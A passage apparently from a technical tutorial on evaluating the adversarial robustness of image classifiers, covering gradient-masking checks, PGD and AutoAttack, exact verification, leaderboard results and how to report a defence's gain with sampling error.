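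Mosbach and colleagues' logit-pairing results show the same sign. They ran SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs without computing gradients, and it beat the short PGD attack on MNIST. LSQ's accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA and 70.6% under short PGD. But SPSA also beat short PGD on the PGD-trained network, where accuracy was 92.9% under SPSA and 95.2% under short PGD. The sign can therefore indicate a weak attack on a sound model.

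Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image, because the two attacks can have the same average success rate even when only the black-box attack succeeds on some images. They recommend using a substitute network as similar to the defended model as possible, and also a strong adversarially trained one.

**Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success.** With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can replace any image with a picture from another class. If the attack still fails, it is not searching properly, unless the model gives every image the same label. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against epsilon until accuracy reaches zero. At an epsilon of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy should already be no better than guessing.

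**Random search finds errors that the attack missed.** Random search is inefficient in thousands of dimensions, so it should not succeed where a working gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points per image. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand points on about a hundred images, starting far from the original image and moving closer after each success.

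One sign that the attack has failed is that a larger epsilon does not cause more errors. Every change allowed at a small epsilon is also allowed at a larger one, so accuracy should never rise and should fall substantially as epsilon grows. If accuracy levels off above zero, the steps may be too short to use the additional range.

Carlini and colleagues add two checks that help locate the fault. If a defence uses randomness, the tester can fix the random numbers and attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, because randomness can no longer be stopping it. The tester can also remove the parts meant to make the model robust and attack what remains. If that still looks robust, something unrelated to the defence is blocking the attack.

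### A worked checklist on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported results for all five checks in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Their form of PGD training allows changes of up to 8/255 to pixels that strongly influence the prediction and up to 7/255 to the rest. They don't name the dataset where they report the checks, but the 43.65% accuracy under 20-step PGD matches their main CIFAR-10 result for a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was 83.42%.

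| Check | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | 1 PGD step | 76.31 |
| | 20 PGD steps | 43.65 |
| Black-box against white-box | 20-step images from another adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 59.17 |
| Unlimited changes | Epsilon of 255/255 | 0 |
| Random search | 100 points around each image that survived PGD | no new errors |
| Larger epsilon | 16/255 | 10.70 |
| | 32/255 | 0.49 |
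| | 64/255 | 0 |

None of the five signs appears, but two of the checks were easy to pass. One PGD step lowered accuracy by only seven points, whereas FGSM lowered it by about 30 points in the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The single step was probably much shorter than epsilon, perhaps the 2/255 used in training, so a full FGSM step would have been a fairer comparison.

The random search used 100 points instead of 100,000. If one in a thousand allowed changes fools the model, a search of 100 random points finds none of them about 90% of the time, while a search of 100,000 almost always finds at least one.

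Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their other results support this better than the checklist does. Two much stronger tests, 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by less than two points, to 42.93% and 41.74% respectively.

### A noisy defence that shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five checks for gradient obfuscation might not cover every case, but developers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defense did not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its developers had run the five checks and found none of the signs.

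Popovic and colleagues tested the defence on 100 ImageNet classes, not on CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 4/255, a ResNet-50 without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD with five restarts. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, six points below the network without noise. All five versions of the defence they tried at this epsilon ended up less accurate than the network without noise.

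The checklist can miss this problem because a noisy gradient still contains some information. PGD makes progress, beats FGSM and succeeds more often as epsilon grows, but it finds fewer errors than it would with a better gradient estimate. Testers should therefore average gradients for any randomized model, although using 25 draws takes 25 times as much computation per step. Popovic and colleagues add that even averaging may not catch every case.

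### Imbalanced gradients

Models without randomness can pass the checklist too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, start from the margin, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$M = \max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y .$$

The model is wrong when $M$ is positive. An attacker can increase $M$ by raising a wrong logit or lowering the correct one, but these may require opposite changes to a pixel. Suppose that brightening the pixel lowers the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3. $M$ then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck, even though darkening the pixel might eventually have raised the wrong logit enough to cause an error. An attack that uses cross-entropy can get stuck in the same way.

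Ma and colleagues applied the checks to four variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under their own attack, which begins by pursuing one of the two aims at a time.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Images from other networks | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 76.9 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 89.1 | 45.1 |
| FeaScatter | 77.4 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 88.9 | 42.2 |
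| Bilateral | 71.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 90.8 | 39.4 |
| Sense | 72.7 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 90.1 | 39.9 |

PGD beat FGSM and both black-box attacks on every model. It also reached 100% success when changes to the image were unlimited, and testing 100,000 random points per image revealed no errors that PGD had missed. Yet the true robust accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the accuracy measured under PGD in every row. The black-box test with adversarial images from other networks was weak because those networks had no adversarial training, and such images often transfer poorly to defended models.

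More computation did not fix the attack on Adv-Interp, which still had 70.7% accuracy on 1,000 images after 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Restarts had lowered the accuracy of CLP and LSQ on MNIST by 25 points or more, but accuracy that barely changes with more restarts does not prove that a model is robust.

One cause of failure is label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to the wrong classes. When Ma and colleagues added it to an undefended network, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but their own attack still reduced accuracy to 0%. In a PGD-trained network, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their attack stayed between 44% and 45%. A developer who adds label smoothing and tests only with PGD could therefore report a false gain of almost six points.

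Carlini and colleagues call their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask testers to work out how a particular defence might be stopping the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this for 13 defences, searching each defence's paper and source code for possible weaknesses and then designing attacks to exploit them. According to Pintor and colleagues, the developers of all 13 had overestimated robustness, even though the evaluation guidelines were already available.

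## Stronger attacks and how much more accuracy they remove

Networks trained on PGD images have mostly usable gradients, so the iterative attack doesn't fail outright, but stronger attacks lower their accuracy by several more points. Mądry and colleagues attacked two such networks using increasing amounts of computation, with an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy (%) |
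|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | – | 0 | 98.8 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | – | 0 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 1 | 7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 20 | 45.8 |

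Each restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as an error if any run fools the model. If a single run fools the model on a given image with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 5%, this probability is 64% for 20 runs and 92% for 50. When $p$ is 0.1%, it is only 5% even for 50 runs, so restarts add few errors on images where a single run almost never succeeds.

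Black-box attacks, which use images made on other networks, lowered accuracy far less than white-box PGD. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD images from an independently trained copy of the network left 64.2% accuracy, and those from an undefended copy left 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy. On MNIST, FGSM images from a network with a different design left 95.4%, slightly less than the 95.6% under white-box FGSM. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign, but here it reflects the weakness of FGSM, since white-box PGD lowered accuracy much more than either attack.

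### The conjecture that PGD is the strongest gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues also took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The final images were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range. Between two of them, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height.

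From this they conjectured that attacks using only gradients of the loss will not find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all of them. They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

The clustered losses show that the starting point has little effect on the loss an attack reaches, but that loss could still be well below the maximum. All 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and loss function, so they could all fall short in the same way. Even a small difference in loss can decide whether the model misclassifies an image. On MNIST, increasing the number of starts from one to 20, with 100 steps each, changed the result for 250 of the 10,000 images. The clustering also depends on the model, since Mosbach and colleagues found widely scattered losses on networks trained with logit pairing.

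Mądry and colleagues tested the conjecture publicly by releasing two more networks, trained in the same way, and inviting attacks on them. They ranked the submissions in the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017).

| Attack on the challenge network | Date | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36 |
| MNIST, PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52 |
| MNIST, PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62 |
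| MNIST, gradient attack on the difference between two logits | May 2018 | 88.85 |
| MNIST, PGD from more varied starting points | February 2020 | 88.13 |
| MNIST, best submission (Guided Local Attack) | August 2021 | 88.00 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | December 2017 | 55.55 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | August 2018 | 45.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71 |

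The best submission in nearly four years lowered MNIST accuracy by only 1.6 points more than PGD with 50 restarts did. The conjecture has therefore held up well for PGD with many restarts on PGD-trained networks. A single run was much less reliable. Compared with FGSM, 100 steps from one start lowered MNIST accuracy by a further 3.8 points, while the best submission lowered it by a further 8.4.

### Changing the loss

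An attacker can also keep the gradient steps but maximise a different quantity. One alternative to cross-entropy is the margin that Ma and colleagues used, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. On the PGD-trained networks, it removed slightly less accuracy than cross-entropy. In the *CIFAR10 challenge*, for example, 20 steps on the margin left 47.76% accuracy, compared with 47.04% for cross-entropy.

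The margin grows or shrinks when a developer multiplies all the logits by a constant, so an extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by another difference between logits. With $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ for the three highest logits, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

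$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class. The margin is -2 and the DLR is -0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes the margin to -2,000 but leaves the DLR at -0.5. The DLR also increases more when the second logit rises than when the correct logit falls by the same amount. Either lowering the correct logit to 4 or raising the second to 4 increases the margin to -1, but the first change gives a DLR of -0.33 and the second gives -0.25.

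A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with that of a chosen class $t$. With the original denominator, the ratio would always be -1 for a correctly classified image if $t$ ranked third, and would have no useful gradient. Croce and Hein therefore replace $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so nine runs can target every one.

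Changing the loss can lower accuracy far more than adding restarts. One CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy but 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. Both attacks used only gradients, so the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues does not hold for defended models in general, although it describes their own networks fairly well.

### Letting the attack choose its step size

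Plain PGD keeps the same step size throughout. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to carry a pixel across its whole range, and halves them when progress slows. The tester chooses only the total number of steps. With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

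- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last check, and the highest loss so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If all eight checks halve the step size, it falls from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/128$. Each update after the first also uses momentum, combining 75% of the proposed move with 25% of the previous one.

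If Auto-PGD starts from the original image, its first step produces the FGSM image, because clipping shortens the $2\epsilon$ step to $\epsilon$. Auto-PGD keeps the image with the highest loss, so its final loss is then never lower than FGSM's.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 defended models, giving all the attacks the same budget. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models when the attacks used the cross-entropy loss and on 35 when they used the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which PGD worked best with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$.

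| Loss | Fixed-step PGD with momentum, step $\epsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

The table gives the average accuracy of the 43 models in per cent. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average accuracy by four to five and a half points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. A tester with time to improve only one part of an iterative attack should therefore choose the loss.

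### AutoAttack

No single attack works best on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack. An image counts as an error if any of the four fools the model.

1. **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** takes 100 steps from one start.
2. **Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR** takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that makes the model err, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
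4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The white-box attacks together take up to 1,900 steps per image, compared with 20 for a typical PGD test. The settings stay the same for every model, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

The table shows percentage accuracies at the usual epsilons for models from earlier comparisons. The "Earlier" column gives the accuracy the models' developers reported.

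| Training | Dataset | Earlier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| FGSM, random start | MNIST | 88.77 | 86.68 | 86.34 | 88.28 | 83.07 | 82.93 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| FGSM, random start | CIFAR-10 | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
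| Free | CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 43.66 | 41.64 | 43.44 | 51.95 | 41.47 |
| FeaScatter | CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adv-Interp | CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |

The earlier figures for the PGD-trained networks match those from the two challenges, so the accuracies are comparable. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 3.0 points, and the overestimate was about the same for random-start FGSM training. On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the one-step-trained network but only 1.1 points for the PGD-trained network, so the earlier tests had made one-step training look closer to PGD training than it was.

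Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models in the study, although it uses no gradients. A likely reason is that adversarial training on MNIST teaches networks to threshold the pixels, which leaves the loss flat in many places. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was usually much weaker than the gradient attacks.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 deterministic models had lower accuracy than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model whose developers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image. Its accuracy was 52.81% under their attack and 52.84% under AutoAttack.

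### How close attacks come to the exact answer

On small networks, a solver can compute robust accuracy exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, studied networks that are linear apart from their ReLU units, which turn an input $v$ into $r=\max(v,0)$. If $v$ always lies between $l<0$ and $h>0$, four inequalities and one on-off variable $a$ describe the unit exactly:

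$$r\ge 0,\quad r\ge v,\quad r\le h\,a,\quad r\le v-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $r$ to equal 0, and setting $a=1$ forces it to equal $v$. The solver either finds an allowed image on which a wrong class scores higher than the correct one or proves that none exists. Many units stay on or stay off across the whole allowed range, so they need no variable. In a PGD-trained network with 400 units, an average of only 55 per image could switch. Checking all 10,000 MNIST test images on this network took about ten hours on eight processors.

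The table compares PGD with the exact results on MNIST. The network classifies some clean images correctly but would misclassify them after some allowed change. The last column gives the share of these images for which PGD failed to find such a change. "Provable bound" means training that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Epsilon | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Exact robust accuracy (%) | Missed by PGD (%) |
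|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 12 |
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 11 |
| Provable bound | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 18 |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 21 |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 43 |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at an epsilon of 0.1, but by almost ten at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly misses images whose nearest successful change is only just within the limit. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 23.48%, and its true robust accuracy was between 22.40% and 22.71%. That network classified only 27% of clean images correctly, so the result is weak evidence about more accurate networks.

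*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measures the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, rather than accuracy at a fixed limit on the change. It tests an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and an adversarially trained version of it. For each of ten images, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack toward each of the nine wrong classes, then used a solver to find the smallest change that would produce that class. The solver finished in 38 of the 90 cases on the undefended network and 81 of 90 on the defended one.

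In the cases it finished, the smallest changes were on average about 12% smaller than those the attack had found. In many cases they were 30% or 40% smaller, because the gradient had first led the attack away from the best solution. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much, which shows a limit of restarts. The gap between the smallest change and the one the attack finds also helps explain why PGD misses images near the perturbation limit. If the smallest successful change is 0.28 but the attack finds only one of 0.31, the tester wrongly counts the image as robust at 0.3.

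The exact results also confirm that training on PGD images can make a network more robust, at least on this scale. In the 35 cases where the solver finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165. But in seven of those cases, it made the network easier to fool, by an average of 12.8%.

### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench ranks defended models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, the best model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. It is a large network from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% accuracy under attack.

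RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its leaderboard, but it also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. These attacks usually remove less than 0.1 points of additional accuracy from ordinary adversarially trained networks, but they can remove much more when the defence contains an unusual component.

| Model | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) | What lowered the accuracy |
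|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with a smooth replacement for part of the model |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | Images made on the network it builds on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |

On AutoAttack results alone, MeanSparse would rank first.

Researchers have also developed newer general-purpose attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the fixed combination in AutoAttack with an automatic search for good combinations of its components. MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the accuracy of the top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Researchers still commonly use AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness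 on 1,024 images per model.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack than the leaderboard's best. Its network uses units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. Without adversarial training, the network kept 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at each step. Habibi and colleagues say this result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard, where most models are deterministic. The accuracy may also fall under an attack designed for the oscillators, because AutoAttack overestimated the accuracy of the stable neural ODE, another model based on a dynamical system, by at least seven points.

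### What I-FGSM is still good for

The iterative attack remains useful as a first check because a 20-step run takes about a hundredth of the steps that the white-box parts of AutoAttack can take. If the short attack reduces accuracy to near zero, the longer one is unnecessary. Otherwise, the tester should run AutoAttack before accepting the result. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack usually lowers the reported accuracy by another two to five points. A fall of 20 points or more suggests that the defence was preventing the iterative attack from finding errors.

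Developers also still train on images from short iterative attacks, because they have to make new images for every batch and AutoAttack would take far too long. Habibi and colleagues use PGD in a third way, as a diagnostic alongside AutoAttack. They run PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five restarts to see whether accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets stronger.

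## Stating how much a defence gains

A defended model's accuracy under attack means little without the accuracy of an undefended model under the same attack. The gain is the difference between the two:

$$G = A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{undefended}}.$$

The accuracies of the defended and undefended models must come from the same attack at the same epsilon, on the same test images. The two models should also have the same design, so that a gain from a larger network isn't mistaken for a gain from the defence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) calls a fixed limit on the attack essential for a fair comparison, because accuracy under attack depends heavily on the size of the allowed change.

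For the one-step-trained MNIST network of Na and colleagues, at an epsilon of 0.3, the calculation in percentage points is:

| Attack | Defended | Undefended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.5 | 10.3 | 84.2 |
| I-FGSM | 60.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

Whether FGSM or PGD shows the larger gain depends on the defence. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, the wide undefended network kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. Compared with this network, the FGSM-trained network gained 62.4 points under FGSM but lost 3.5 points under PGD. The PGD-trained network gained 23.4 points under FGSM and 42.3 under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overrated FGSM training and underrated PGD training.

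### Why both models need a fresh attack

If the undefended model is attacked once and every defended model is run on the saved images, the test measures how well those images transfer between models, not how much each defence gains. Na and colleagues tested 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks on each other's I-FGSM images at an epsilon of 16/255, and their results show how inaccurate a gain measured this way can be.

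| Source of the I-FGSM images | One-step-trained (%) | Undefended (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 51.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| One-step-trained network | 0.0 | 45.9 | -45.9 |
| Each network's own | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same two networks appear to show a large gain, a large loss or no gain, depending on the row. Only the last row shows how much the defence gains, because a white-box attacker would compute gradients on the model under attack.

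Because the best step size differs between models, the tester should also run every setting on both.

### What the gain can prove

A model's accuracy under attack is never lower than its robust accuracy. If the attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to zero, that model's robust accuracy on these test images is also zero. The true gain then equals the defended model's robust accuracy, which is at most its accuracy under attack. Based on the I-FGSM results, one-step training therefore added at most 60.2 points on MNIST, and probably less, given the Carlini-Wagner result.

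If the undefended model keeps some accuracy, both measured accuracies may be too high, so their difference can overstate or understate the true gain, which lies between $-A_{\text{undefended}}$ and $A_{\text{defended}}$. For the FGSM figures on MNIST, that range runs from -10.3 to 94.5 points, so the measured gain of 84.2 is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The tester should first strengthen the attack until the undefended model's accuracy is at or near zero.

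A gain is also an average, so a defence can have a positive gain and still make some images easier to fool. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

### The price in clean accuracy

The gain leaves out what the defence does to unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and errors on attacked images are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If all errors cost the same, a short calculation gives the break-even point. Let $C$ be the loss of clean accuracy, and suppose that an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images. The defence reduces the total number of errors when

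$$q\,G > (1-q)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points, and raised its accuracy on attacked images by 42.3 points. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of the images.

### The attack can reverse a ranking

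Developers usually want to know which of several defences is best. Subtracting the same undefended accuracy from each defence's score does not change the ranking, but changing the attack can. These are the six 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks of Na and colleagues at an epsilon of 2/255. Accuracy is in per cent, and $d$ is the difference between each network's two ranks.

| Training | FGSM | Rank | I-FGSM | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
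|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 86.0 | 1 | 59.4 | 6 | -5 | 25 |
| Ensemble | 84.1 | 2 | 63.5 | 5 | -3 | 9 |
| Cascade | 82.6 | 3 | 69.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cascade with pivot loss | 82.4 | 4 | 73.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One-step with pivot loss | 81.6 | 5 | 64.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 77.6 | 6 | 66.8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The network with the highest accuracy under FGSM has the lowest under I-FGSM. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite ones. The squared differences add up to 54, so for $n = 6$ networks

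$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{6 \times 35} \approx -0.54.$$

Six networks are too few to show that rankings under the two attacks generally disagree. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this negative about 15% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the plain one-step-trained network, without which the correlation is only -0.20. Still, the table shows that a high FGSM score is no guide to choosing among these six networks.

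Stronger tests can also change how defences rank. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, a one-step method called SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, five points more than PGD training without averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, SSAT fell to 38.3%, six points below PGD training at 44.3%. Both differences are several times larger than the variation between training runs.

The ranking of defences can also depend on epsilon. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet at a range of perturbation limits. Under the per-pixel limit, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in the ranking as epsilon changed. They tested 1,000 images per model, so chance may explain some of the moves between defences with similar scores. They recommend ranking defences by the area under the curve of accuracy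 against epsilon, relative to the best that any defence in the pool achieves on each image. This avoids having to choose one epsilon, but a defence's score then depends on which others are in the pool.

A developer who compares a new defence with an older one should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for the older one. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence's developers reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, so the comparison should use 80%.

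### The worst case for each image

Testers who run several attacks often measure the accuracy under each one and report the lowest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows why this can greatly overstate the model's robustness. Suppose a test set has two images, and the first attack fools the model only on image one while the second fools it only on image two. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the tester reports 50%. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each image, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

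Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a} c_a(x)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x} c_a(x).$$

The attacker can choose a different attack for each image on the left side, but must use one attack for the whole test set on the right. The two sides are equal only if a single attack fools the model on every image where any attack succeeds. If there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and each attack fools the model on only one image, different for each attack, the right side is $1 - 1/n$ and the left side is zero.

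Real differences are usually much smaller. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives both figures for 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.28% under the strongest single attack and 44.04% in the worst case per image, a difference of 24 images. The difference was below 0.1 percentage points for 14 of the 25 models. The largest was 2.17 points (29.10% against 26.93%), on a model whose developers had reported 66.9%.

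The calculation requires no extra attacks. The tester records the results in a table with a row for each image and a column for each attack, and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies the clean version and every attacked version correctly. Goodfellow advises citing only this combined figure as evidence that a defence is strong, and using the separate figures to diagnose gradient masking. If the model has random components, an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time, so the tester should choose the attack that does best on average over several predictions.

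### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of all the images the model might meet. If the accuracy is $p$ on $n$ images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 5 for 100. A 95% margin is about twice as wide. The error is smaller near 0% and 100% but never disappears. If an attack fools the model on all of 100 images, the result is still consistent with an accuracy of up to 3% on new ones.

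When two defences are tested on the same images, comparing them image by image gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose each classifies about half of 10,000 images correctly under attack, and exactly one of them is right on 1,000 of those images, the first on 550 and the second on 450. The first then leads by one percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But images that both defences get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Using only the other 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the lead is probably real. McNemar's test works this way, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) uses it to compare results for language models.

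Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between training runs. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this variation was ten times the sampling error for random-start FGSM training. Three runs on the same 10,000 images also cannot be treated as a sample of 30,000, because repeated predictions on the same images are not independent. *CÆNL* (2026) makes this point about its own results.

The margin also doesn't account for the weakness of the attack. The margin on Na and colleagues' 60.2% is about one point either way, but robust accuracy could be tens of points lower.

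### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the attack from the published description. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to list every setting, explain how they chose it, and release the code and the exact model they tested. They mention that the researchers who re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The description should also name the software library and version, since Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same attack.

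The table lists what to state, with a CIFAR-10 example whose numbers are invented but consistent with one another.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Epsilon and pixel scale | 8/255, with pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Step size (alpha) | 2/255, on the same scale |
| Iterations (k) | 100, for a maximum travel of 25 times epsilon |
| Start | Random point, drawn evenly from the allowed range |
| Restarts | 4, so five runs per image |
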